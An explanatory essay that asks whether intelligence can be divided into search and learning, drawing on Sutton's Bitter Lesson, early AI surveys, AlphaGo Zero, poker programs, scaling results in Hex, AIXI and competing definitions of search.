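# Search and learning as the components of intelligence, and the objections to that division

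## The claim that intelligence consists of search and learning

Search and learning are two broad families of technique in artificial intelligence (AI). A program searches when it produces possible answers to a problem and checks them until one is good enough. A program learns when experience makes a lasting change to it that improves what it does later. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton's essay on seventy years of AI research, singled out these two families as the ones that keep improving as computing power grows. Other writers have treated the pair, or a pair close to it, as the parts from which engineers could build an intelligent system, or even as a description of thinking in general. These claims go further than Sutton's and need separate evidence.

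### A small example and some vocabulary

One puzzle consists of two bent nails that hook together and separate only at one angle. A person who has never handled it turns the nails, pulls, meets resistance and tries another angle, until the nails separate after a quarter of an hour. A week and a few dozen repetitions later, the same person sees how the nails lie and separates them in one movement. The first attempt was mostly search, and the later one was easy because the person had learned enough to have almost nothing left to search for.

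Even on the first attempt, the person had some guidance, because a little slack in one direction showed where to keep trying. Herbert Simon (1962) wrote in *The Architecture of Complexity* that such guidance can come from feedback on the paths a solver has just tried, or from previous experience with similar problems, which can reduce or eliminate trial and error. He illustrated feedback with a safe that has ten dials, each with one hundred settings. A burglar working blindly must try, on average, about half of the 100¹⁰ combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, and the average falls to 10 × 50, or five hundred.

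The part of a current AI system that learns is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the network's outputs come closer to what its makers want. People then use the network, normally with its parameters fixed. Computation used on a particular problem at this stage is called test-time compute.

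Search and learning can be closely intertwined in a single program through a policy and a value function. A policy is a rule, often a trained network, that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as twisting left when the nails lie in a certain position. A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation. For example, it might rate an angle highly because the extra slack there probably leads somewhere. Engineers often train both, and a search procedure can then use the policy to choose which moves to try first and the value function to choose which lines to drop.

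### What Sutton claimed

Sutton begins with the falling price of computation. He argues that researchers mostly work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones.

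He gives four examples of the pattern. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and programs there also learned a value function by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks displaced methods that looked for edges or other features chosen by hand.

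In Sutton's account, only Go combined search and learning successfully. Progress in chess came almost entirely from search, and he notes that learning played no big role in the 1997 program. Progress in speech and vision came from learning. The four cases are good evidence that each family of methods benefits from more computation, but much weaker evidence that an intelligent system needs both, or that it needs nothing else.

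Sutton also words the claim modestly, calling search and learning the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily". *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning*, a Fields Institute talk, similarly predicted a greater role for search, learning and "all things scalable", which could include other methods.

Sutton also does not list the components of the mind. His second lesson is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He argues that they should build in only general methods that can find and capture that complexity. He wants AI agents that can discover as people can, but he does not specify what human discovery consists of.

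### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that intelligence is search and learning can mean three different things. Sutton makes a claim about methods, that search and learning are the techniques that keep improving as computation grows. A stronger claim, about design, is that engineers can build an intelligent system from a search part and a learning part. The third claim, about cognition, is that all thinking is search, learning or a combination of them.

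The claim about methods does not entail the claim about design. A technique can improve indefinitely and still leave some of the job undone, just as a better engine does not steer a car. A 2026 commentary on the economics site Econlib takes roughly this position. It credits Sutton with being right about scaling but argues that scaling alone is not enough, citing the training technique in which human raters score a model's outputs as a place where human judgement still enters. One reader replied that a call for better general learning algorithms does not refute Sutton. That is correct for the claim about methods, which can be true whether or not search and learning suffice for a finished system. The entailment also fails because a method that engineers use to make a system need not remain a part of it. A vision network is the product of learning, but it may contain nothing that learns once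 its parameters are fixed.

A method that works in a program may not be the one people use, as chess shows. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon reported that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches of possible play, while programs of the time sometimes explored a million or more. They also thought brute-force search was an unpromising route to good chess. Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997 proved them wrong about that, but it had no bearing on their description of grandmasters. The defeated researchers in Sutton's account complained that people didn't play chess by deep search. They may well have been correct, but that was no reason to expect the program to lose.

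The claim about design is that an intelligent system with these two parts is possible. The claim about cognition covers all thinking in any mind, so no single successful machine could establish it. The claim about cognition also does not imply the claim about design, because a mind might only search and learn yet have no separate part for either, if one tissue or process did both.

### Earlier divisions of the problem

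Attempts to divide intelligence into components go back to the first years of AI. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 survey of the field, used five headings: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Search came first because a machine that can check answers will eventually solve any solvable problem by trying every possibility, although in practice it would never finish. Minsky estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices in checkers and 10¹²⁰ in chess, far too many for better hardware to handle.

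The other headings were included largely to remedy the shortcomings of search. Pattern recognition sorts problems so that a machine applies each of its methods only where the method suits. Learning uses earlier experience to guide search. Planning replaces the given search with a smaller, more appropriate one. Induction supplies the models of its surroundings that a machine needs to handle broad classes of problems.

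A defender of the two-part division can try to reduce these five to two by counting planning as search, and pattern recognition and induction as things a network learns. Minsky had a practical reason for keeping them separate. Simple learning systems, he wrote, are useful only when situations recur, and pattern recognition has to link new cases to old ones. Networks now form many such links in training, so the reduction looks more natural today than it did in 1961.

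The claim also depends on where one draws the line between search and learning, which has moved. Minsky classed hill-climbing as search. In this method, one varies each of a machine's parameters slightly to find which direction improves the output, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. He valued it because the effort of finding the direction grows only about linearly with the number of parameters. Engineers train neural networks with a closely related procedure and call it learning. Minsky called his division of the field convenient and remarked that no generally accepted theory of intelligence existed.

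Newell and Simon's heuristic search hypothesis says that a symbol system solves problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until it produces a solution. A symbol system is a machine that creates and alters structures of symbols, and Newell and Simon included both computers and human beings in this class. They defined stating a problem as specifying a test that solutions must pass and a generator that produces candidates. If every step offers B options, a search D steps deep has B^D possible paths, so a system with limited resources has to be selective about which ones it explores.

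A search can be so selective that it hardly resembles what people ordinarily call search. Newell and Simon give the example of solving AX + B = CX + D for X. One could substitute numbers for X until one fits. A better generator compares the equation with the form of the desired answer, subtracts CX and B from both sides and divides by A − C, which gives X = (D − B)/(A − C). Newell and Simon concede that this method, which generates only one option at each step, involves no error, but they still count it as search.

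Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search a system performs does not measure its intelligence, because a system that knows enough goes straight to the goal. Chess masters come close to this because they recognise familiar patterns on the board, each of which suggests suitable moves. Master-level play may require about 50,000 such patterns. Their hypothesis is about problem solving. They denied that any single "intelligence principle" exists, and said that symbols and search together do not come close to covering the whole of AI.

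Simon had come closer to the claim about cognition in 1962, when he wrote that human problem solving involves "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". He derived selectivity from feedback and previous experience, so this amounts to saying that search and learning cover all of problem solving. His examples were proving theorems, solving puzzles, playing chess, making investments and balancing assembly lines, which all have a goal and some way of recognising progress towards it. They give no reason to extend the conclusion to perception, conversation or riding a bicycle.

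### Two recent variants

Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, draws on Sutton but calls the two components "search and approximation". He defines search as constructing a solution within a given structure. For example, a program with a map might try every route with one turn, then every route with two, and so on until one reaches the destination. He defines approximation as adjusting the parameters of a model that maps inputs to outputs until its outputs roughly match the training data. Search gives answers that people can verify, but it requires a lot of computation when there are many possibilities. Approximation handles noisy data well and runs efficiently on current hardware, but it is unreliable and needs a great deal of data and energy.

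Bennett replaced "learning" with "approximation" because a program can learn by searching through possible hypotheses one by one until it finds one that fits the data. The new term removes this overlap, but it also changes what the second component covers, since such a program learns without approximating in his sense.

His claim is about design, and he qualifies it. He says some systems fit neither category neatly, such as collectives of living cells that organise themselves as a body grows or repairs damage. He also adds to search and learning what he calls meta-approaches, principles for deciding what makes one hypothesis better than another, such as a preference for simple models. A searcher needs such a standard to rank its candidates, and the terms "search" and "learning" do not specify one.

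In *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt (2025) separates knowledge from reasoning and borrows the terms crystallized and fluid intelligence for the abilities that rest on them. Crystallized intelligence is how well a system performs with very little thinking, for example in a single pass through a trained network. Fluid intelligence is how much it improves when it uses all its available computation to think. In AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, crystallized intelligence is the performance of the policy network alone, and fluid intelligence is the improvement from adding a search over future moves.

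An experimenter can measure the division between knowledge and fluid intelligence, but it is not the same as the division between search and learning. Knowledge is the result of learning, and Cotton-Barratt allows for a system that has plenty of knowledge but no longer learns, because its operators reset it between sessions. Fluid intelligence is the difference between two scores, so its size depends on the knowledge that determined the lower score. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that clean definitions are hard to give for people, because their thinking often relies on concepts and habits they already have.

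Even people who divide intelligence into two parts don't agree on the terms. The blog post *The Bitter AGI Lesson* lists search and reasoning as the minimum components of an intelligent system. It treats search as separate from reasoning, whereas Cotton-Barratt's division counts AlphaGo's search as an example of reasoning.

### What a clean split requires

Judging whether any of these pairs divides intelligence well requires a standard for good divisions. Simon developed one for complex systems in general, which he called near-decomposability. A system meets it when interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them.

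His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose temperatures start uneven everywhere. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is almost uniform.

Heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j at a rate rᵢⱼ per degree of temperature difference between them. This rate is zero if the cubicles share no wall, large if they share a partition inside a room, and at most some small ε if the wall of a room separates them. In a table of these rates with the cubicles listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and all entries outside the blocks are small or zero. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others over short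 periods. Over long periods the other rooms affect it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

A division of intelligence into search and learning is a clean split if people can identify the two parts and change them one at a time, and if the parts together cover the whole. The building meets these conditions. An observer can draw the blocks by knowing which cubicle belongs to which room. Because ε is small, someone can heat one room and leave the rest nearly unchanged for some hours. The table has a row for every cubicle, and the outer walls keep out all other influences.

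In an AI system, identification means pointing to a piece of code, a network or a stage of processing and saying, on grounds fixed beforehand, that it is the search part. Separate change means, for instance, allowing more search while the parameters stay fixed, or training further while the search procedure stays fixed, and finding that the effect of either change does not depend heavily on the state of the other part. Coverage means that everything the system does counts as search or learning. Simon could stipulate coverage for his building, but anyone proposing a theory of intelligence has to argue for it.

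A system can fail the test of separate change even when its parts have names. Nine years after Minsky proposed his five headings, Minsky and Papert (1970) reported in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* that they could no longer cleanly separate their programs for harder problems into pattern recognition, tree search, learning, planning and other such parts. In their robot system, a low-level program might be following a line that gradually disappeared. This suggested a reflection on a smooth, shiny surface, which helped to identify the object, and that could change the whole plan for handling it. They also proposed a line-finder that was deliberately worse at finding lines than it could be, because the rest of the system could handle the kinds of errors it made. Improving that component by itself might have made the whole system worse.

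Near-decomposability comes in degrees, and Simon points out that the number of systems that qualify depends on how small one requires ε to be. He also notes that an economy divides fairly well into industries, with the exception of consumption, which has strong links to most of them and so needs special provision in the analysis. A value function may be a similar exception in an AI system, since learning shapes it and search relies on it.

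The claim about methods does not depend on any of these tests, because a technique can scale however entangled it becomes with others. The claim about design requires search and learning to be identifiable parts that engineers can work on separately, and the two together must suffice for the system in question. For the claim about cognition, coverage is the hardest test, and the simplest way to meet it is to define "search" and "learning" more broadly. Bennett observes that in theory one can frame any problem as a search problem. That framing would meet the coverage test, but if every process counts as search, nobody can say which part of a mind or a machine is the search part.

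## Game-playing programs, where the two parts can be separated

Game-playing programs provide the best support for the claim about design. Their engineers usually write the search and the trained part as separate components, so they can switch off the search and see how much worse the program plays. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017 as a successor to AlphaGo. It learned Go without human games, and everything it learned is in a single network.

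### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

The network takes a board position s, together with the last few positions before it, and outputs (p, v) = f_θ(s), where θ stands for the parameters. The policy, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The value function gives v, a number between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win).

AlphaGo Zero runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move, though it could play the move with the highest probability without searching. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a version that makes 1,600 passes per move during training, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree to its edge. There the network evaluates the position once, and the search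 attaches the network's probabilities to the moves available from that position. The search then goes back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the network's evaluation, v, in each move's average value.

On the way down, the search always takes the move a with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move. P(s,a) is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search. N(s,a) is the move's visit count, and ΣN is the total for all moves from s. The constant c determines how much weight the search gives to moves it has hardly tried.

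Suppose that c = 1 and that the search has made nine visits from some position. Eight went to move A, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.2, and one went to move B, with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.6. The square root of nine is 3, so A scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 3/9 = 0.57 and B scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 3/2 = 1.30. The search takes B, although A has the better average, because the network gave B a higher P and the search has visited it only once. B's bonus, the second term in its score, shrinks as the search visits B more. If B's average stayed at 0.4 and no other move competed, the search would take B twelve times in a row before A had the higher score again.

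When the passes are finished, the program chooses its move by visit count. For the first thirty moves of a training game, it picks at random in proportion to the counts, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. Counts are more reliable than averages because one lucky evaluation can give a move a high average, but a move gets many visits only if its score stays high.

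### How the search trains the network

The visit counts usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do. AlphaGo Zero's training method uses this difference. The program plays against itself, and for every position it stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the final result, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss:

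l = (z − v)² − π·log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the value estimate. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares, so training raises the probability of a move that the network gave 20% but that received 60% of the visits. The last term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

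The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce even better visit counts, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a slightly more general program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In matches of a hundred games, AlphaZero beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, because its network directed the search to the most promising lines. *Learning to Play*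 (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one for chess cannot play Go.

### Playing strength without search

Silver and colleagues entered two forms of a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for forty days, in a tournament of Go programs. The full program searched for five seconds per move, while the other form used the network alone and always played the move with the highest probability. The full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, and the network alone reached 3,055. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games, so with a lead of 2,130 points the version with search would win practically every game.

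Even without search, the trained network was a strong player. Using a single pass through the network to choose each move, it was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. That older version used both networks and search, with the help of 176 graphics processors.

The exact size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the Elo ratings of unchanged programs could shift considerably when other programs joined or left the comparison. The network rated 3,055 had also learned from the results of millions of searches, so the comparison measures only what search adds during play. It remains a standard illustration nine years later. Slides for a Stanford course (2026) use the results from Go, along with others from poker, to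 show the benefit of computation at test time.

### Search in poker

In poker, a program has to plan without seeing the opponent's cards. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) puts the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at 10¹⁶¹. Programs therefore begin with a simplified game that treats similar hands, and similar bets, as identical. The solution to this simplified game is a complete but rough strategy, called a blueprint. During a hand, the program can then search for a finer strategy for the part of the game it has reached. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) reports that Libratus, which worked this way, defeated four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

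Brown and Sandholm measured the effect of this search by calculating how much a perfect opponent could gain from a strategy's mistakes. In one smaller version of the game, a blueprint that sorted about 55 million situations into 200 groups lost 684.6 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand to such an opponent. A blueprint with 20,000 groups still lost 345.5. Adding the best form of search to the 200-group blueprint reduced its loss to 113.3, so searching during play helped more than making the precomputed strategy a hundred times finer.

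Search also had a large effect in actual matches. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) played their program Modicum against Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer poker competition. Modicum lost by 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand (give or take 13) when it used the blueprint alone, but won by 6 (give or take 5) when it searched. Preparing its strategy took 700 core hours (hours of work by one processor core), compared with about two million for Baby Tartanian8, which did no searching during play.

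These results compare calculating in advance with calculating during play, which is not quite the same division as learning and search. An algorithm produced the blueprints by repeatedly playing through the simplified game and correcting its strategy. This resembles learning from experience, but the result was a table rather than a trained network. Brown and colleagues also tried a version of Modicum in which a neural network estimated the values of some positions. It lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10.

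Search can also make a poker program worse. In another of Brown and Sandholm's games, a simple form of search raised the loss of a good blueprint from 41.4 to 396.8. This search assumed that both players had followed the blueprint up to that point, and an opponent who had not could exploit the assumption.

Their coin game shows why the assumption is dangerous. One player sees how a coin has landed and can either sell it or play on. Selling earns an average of 50 cents if the coin shows heads and loses an average of 50 cents if it shows tails. If the player plays on, the opponent guesses the side, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. The opponent does best to guess heads 25% of the time. If the two selling prices are swapped, the opponent should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage is unchanged. A search of the guessing stage alone cannot find the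 right frequency, because that frequency depends on the value of an option the first player has already turned down.

The same difficulty affects value functions. In Go, one number per position is enough to guide a search. Brown and colleagues show that it is not enough in a variant of rock-paper-scissors where a win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does the same, all three choices have an average value of zero, so a search that stops after one move and looks up these values cannot recover the proportions. Modicum's search therefore lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game, and each position has a different value for each strategy. When Modicum used a single value instead, it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 (give or take 8).

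Researchers have since found other ways to adapt the design to hidden information. *MAPLE* (2026) describes an AlphaZero-style method that combines searches by averaging their recommended policies rather than their values. Search and trained parts can therefore work together in such games, but the information passed between them has to change. Noam Brown told Imbue's podcast (*Noam Brown, FAIR*) that the ways of using extra computation in poker and Go had been "relatively domain specific".

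### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search and learning can substitute for each other in Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board and try to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training. He then took snapshots trained on a nine-by-nine board and varied their search during play from one position to 512 positions per move, without changing the networks.

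For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the test-time compute. A network that needs to examine 225 positions per move would need about 15 after ten times as much training, and one after a hundred times as much. More training could not reduce the search further, because a search of one position is just the network's own judgement.

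Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training. He thinks the result arises because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network for every position that could arise.

The constant rate moderately supports the claim that search and learning can change separately. Jones found that, over the middle range of strength, ten times as much training adds about 500 Elo points. By his exchange rate, a fifteenfold larger search should add about as much, whether the network has had little training or a lot. This pattern does not hold near perfect play, where neither more training nor more search can improve the program. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalysed some of his data and stressed that the search used in training was fixed at 64 positions per move, so all of the variation came from search during play.

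But Jones's two quantities do not correspond neatly to learning and search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which studied AlphaZero on the games Connect Four and Pentago, calculated training computation from the searches in self-play and left out the adjustment of the parameters, because that took much less computation. Jones's players also searched during training. Most of what he measured is therefore probably a trade-off between searching beforehand, with the results stored in a network, and searching when the position comes up.

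### AIXI, the idealised version

Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) takes the combination of learning and planning to its theoretical limit. It describes an agent called AIXI that joins two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best actions for an agent that already knows the probabilities in its environment. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction predicts observations when those probabilities are unknown. AIXI uses Solomonoff's theory to supply the probabilities that decision theory requires.

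At each step the agent performs an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. In a common notation, its action at step k is

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · M(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)

where M(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The second line is the learning part. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and each program q is a hypothesis about how the environment works. The sum includes only programs that output exactly the observations and rewards in question when given the agent's actions. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. As the agent gathers experience, the programs that predicted something else drop out, and the shortest remaining ones contribute most to the sum. *Open Problems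 in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the approximation M(x) ≈ 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x.

The first line is the search part. The term in brackets adds up the rewards from the present step k to the last step m that the agent considers. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do next, weighted by M, and each max picks the best action given everything that could follow. "Arg max" means the formula returns the action itself, not its value. Alternating max and Σ covers every possible future. With four actions and ten possible responses at each step, planning ten steps ahead involves 40¹⁰ futures, or about 10¹⁶.

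This planning would take an enormous amount of time, but a computer could finish it. It could not finish the sum over programs, because one cannot always tell which programs belong in the sum. Some run for a very long time before producing any output, others run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can distinguish the two. A computer could approach the right weights by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it would not know how close it was. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* attributes the problem to the infinite number of hypotheses, but some infinite sums can be calculated, such as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ….

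*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) proposed a computable substitute that limits the time t and the length l of the programs it considers. Its computation time is of the order of t·2^l, so each bit added to the length limit doubles this time, and a limit of 100 bits multiplies t by about 10³⁰.

AIXI is the clearest example of the two-part design. One can replace its predictive model, M, with the true probabilities, if they are known, without changing the planning, or keep M and plan only a few steps ahead. However, nobody can build AIXI, so it supports the two-part design only in principle. It leaves open whether a system with limited computing power should have the same two parts.

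### Identifying and changing the parts

A finished AlphaGo Zero easily passes the test of identification, because an engineer can tell the tree search from the network before the program has played a game. The two are harder to separate during training, because the search produces the examples from which the network learns. One therefore can't divide the network's 3,055 Elo points into a share due to learning and a share due to search.

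Switching search off is one way to test whether the two parts can be changed separately. Silver and colleagues also kept the search the same and changed the network, training four designs on the same stored games. A newer type of network improved the program's rating by more than 600 points, and merging the policy and the value function into one network added about another 600. They also trained a network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was beating it within a day of starting to train.

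A newer result supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* compared a training method called KLENT with AlphaZero's on full-sized Go, giving both the same amount of simulated play. The test games used a search of 800 simulations per move, and the player trained with KLENT won all of them.

The history of computer chess gives less support to a clear division between search and learning. Conventional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose its best move and skips lines that cannot affect the result. Silver and colleagues note that earlier chess programs with Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than alpha-beta programs, and that alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those that used faster, handwritten evaluations. AlphaZero changed both parts, whereas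 changing only one had made programs weaker. They suggest this is probably because a neural network sometimes badly misjudges a position. Alpha-beta search can carry the largest such error up to the choice of move, while Monte Carlo search averages over many positions, so errors tend to cancel out.

AlphaGo Zero's search settings also depended on its network. The engineers tuned them with a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the forty-day run. The search and the network can therefore be changed separately only in some ways. Engineers can lengthen the search or train the network further and expect the program to improve, but they must consider the kind of network when choosing the kind of search.

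### What the designers supplied

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from random play, but their designers had already specified the problem in detail, most importantly by supplying the rules. The search used the rules to list the legal moves, work out the position after each move, and recognise and score a finished game. In Newell and Simon's terms, the rules provided both the generator and the test. They were also a perfect world model, which is rarely available outside games. MuZero, a later program, learned its own model to use in its search.

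The designers also decided how the network would receive the board. For chess, Silver and colleagues encoded each position as 119 grids of eight by eight squares, which recorded information such as the placement of pieces over the last eight positions, castling rights and repetitions. The output was another stack of grids, with room for 4,672 possible moves. They report that training worked well with many reasonable encodings. But *WallZero* (2026) cites studies in which game-specific features sped up training in Go and improved play in chess.

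The rules also supplied the reward: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in AlphaZero, 0 for a draw. Nobody had to decide what counted as good play or how to weigh one goal against another. AIXI's formula likewise takes the rewards as given, along with the set of actions and the number of steps to plan ahead.

Self-play always gave the program an opponent about as good as itself, because both sides in these games have the same task. It also let AlphaZero play 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. Each game started from a new board, and losing did no harm.

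## What counts as search

AlphaGo Zero's tree search clearly counts as search, but most systems are harder to classify. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to programs that try out rewordings of a prompt, programs that choose a neural network's design, and AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Such an agent may take one action after another without comparing two plans. Whether thinking consists of search and learning depends partly on whether such cases count as search, and writers on AI have used at least five definitions that give different answers.

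### Five definitions

An early definition of search uses a problem space, which consists of a set of states, operators that turn one state into another, and a test for whether a state meets the goal. A program searches by starting from its current state and applying operators until it reaches a state that passes the test. The General Problem Solver (GPS), a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, worked this way. According to notes from the University of Texas at Austin, GPS worked out the difference between the current state and the goal, then selected operators relevant to reducing it.

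A*, a standard route-finding method, searches a problem space in which the states are junctions and the operators are roads. For each junction it has reached, it adds the distance travelled so far to the straight-line distance to the destination, then continues from the junction with the lowest total. Suppose junction P is 3 km from the start by road and 8 km from the destination in a straight line, while junction Q is 5 km from the start and 4 km from the destination. The totals are 11 and 9, so A* continues from Q. If the road onward from Q winds for 7 km, that route is 12 km long, and A* tries P before accepting that route. If the road from P takes 8.5 km, the route through P is shorter, at 11.5 km.

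*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter condition. It calls a system an optimiser if the system internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because only the person who designed it did any searching. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal algorithm, however good its results are. The paper calls a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser. Its definition of an optimiser relies on the word "search" without defining it.

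Abram Demski responded to their work in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process, in his terms, can try any option, get feedback on it and try another, and only its final choice matters. A control process can take only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile steers by its sensors and cannot fly the route again, and every turn it makes affects which turns are still possible. Many systems combine the two. A chess program is a controller during the game, because every move counts, but it finds each move by selection.

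Demski admits that he has no formal line between selection and control. The difficulty of getting feedback doesn't separate them cleanly. A program can test every option if testing is easy, and has to commit to one untested if testing is impossibly hard, but gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, often gets noisy feedback and still looks like selection, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. A more useful criterion is whether only the end result matters. A gambler who plays slot machines with fixed odds can return to any machine at any time, which resembles selection, but every pull wins or loses real money, so Demski classes this as control. Evolution doesn't fit this criterion, because he considers it obviously a selection process, yet it never stops to deliver a final result. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be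 two ways of analysing a system, and that a chess program is best analysed both ways.

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov defines a search process as one that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one. The more candidates it considers, the more search-like it is. His central examples are A* and gradient descent, and his central counterexample is a thermostat. People rank low on this scale, since Vendrov estimates that a human problem solver directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities.

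John Wentworth objected to this definition in the comments. He describes a general search process as one that takes in a problem from some broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Listing possible actions and checking their consequences is one very inefficient way to do this. He points out that people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. He and Vendrov largely agree about what people do, but Wentworth sees it as a more advanced form of search, while Vendrov calls it "not very search-like". Wentworth's post *What’s General-Purpose Search* also counts searching for plans as only one part of general problem solving, alongside gathering information and building models.

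Narrow search means producing several candidates, scoring each and returning the best. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of a network that solves a box-pushing puzzle, gives a precise version, in which the system must generate several partial or complete plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value. Wide search means any process that reaches a good result out of many possible ones, whether or not it compares candidates.

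### Six cases

The last case in the table comes from a forum exchange about the post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. One participant described writing a proof or a poem one line at a time by intuition. They doubted that this was a search over the space of proofs, and thought "selection" was wrong too, because nobody had supplied a set of options to choose from.

| Case | Problem space | Optimiser with an explicit objective | Selection | Candidates evaluated | General problem solving |
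|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* route finding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many | Yes |
| Thermostat | Arguable | No | No, it is control | None | No |
| Evolution | No goal test | Only by analogy | Yes | Very many | Arguable |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many in a long run | Yes |
| Chess network answering at once | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown inside, control in the game | Depends on what counts as evaluating | No |
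| Proof written line by line | Yes | No | No | One | Yes, if the method works widely |

A thermostat fits the wording of the first definition, but Newell and Simon had in mind a system that generates and modifies symbol structures, which would exclude it. The thermostat's states are temperatures, its operators turn the heating on or off, and its test is whether the room has reached the set temperature. But it changes the room itself, and it tests only temperatures the room actually reaches.

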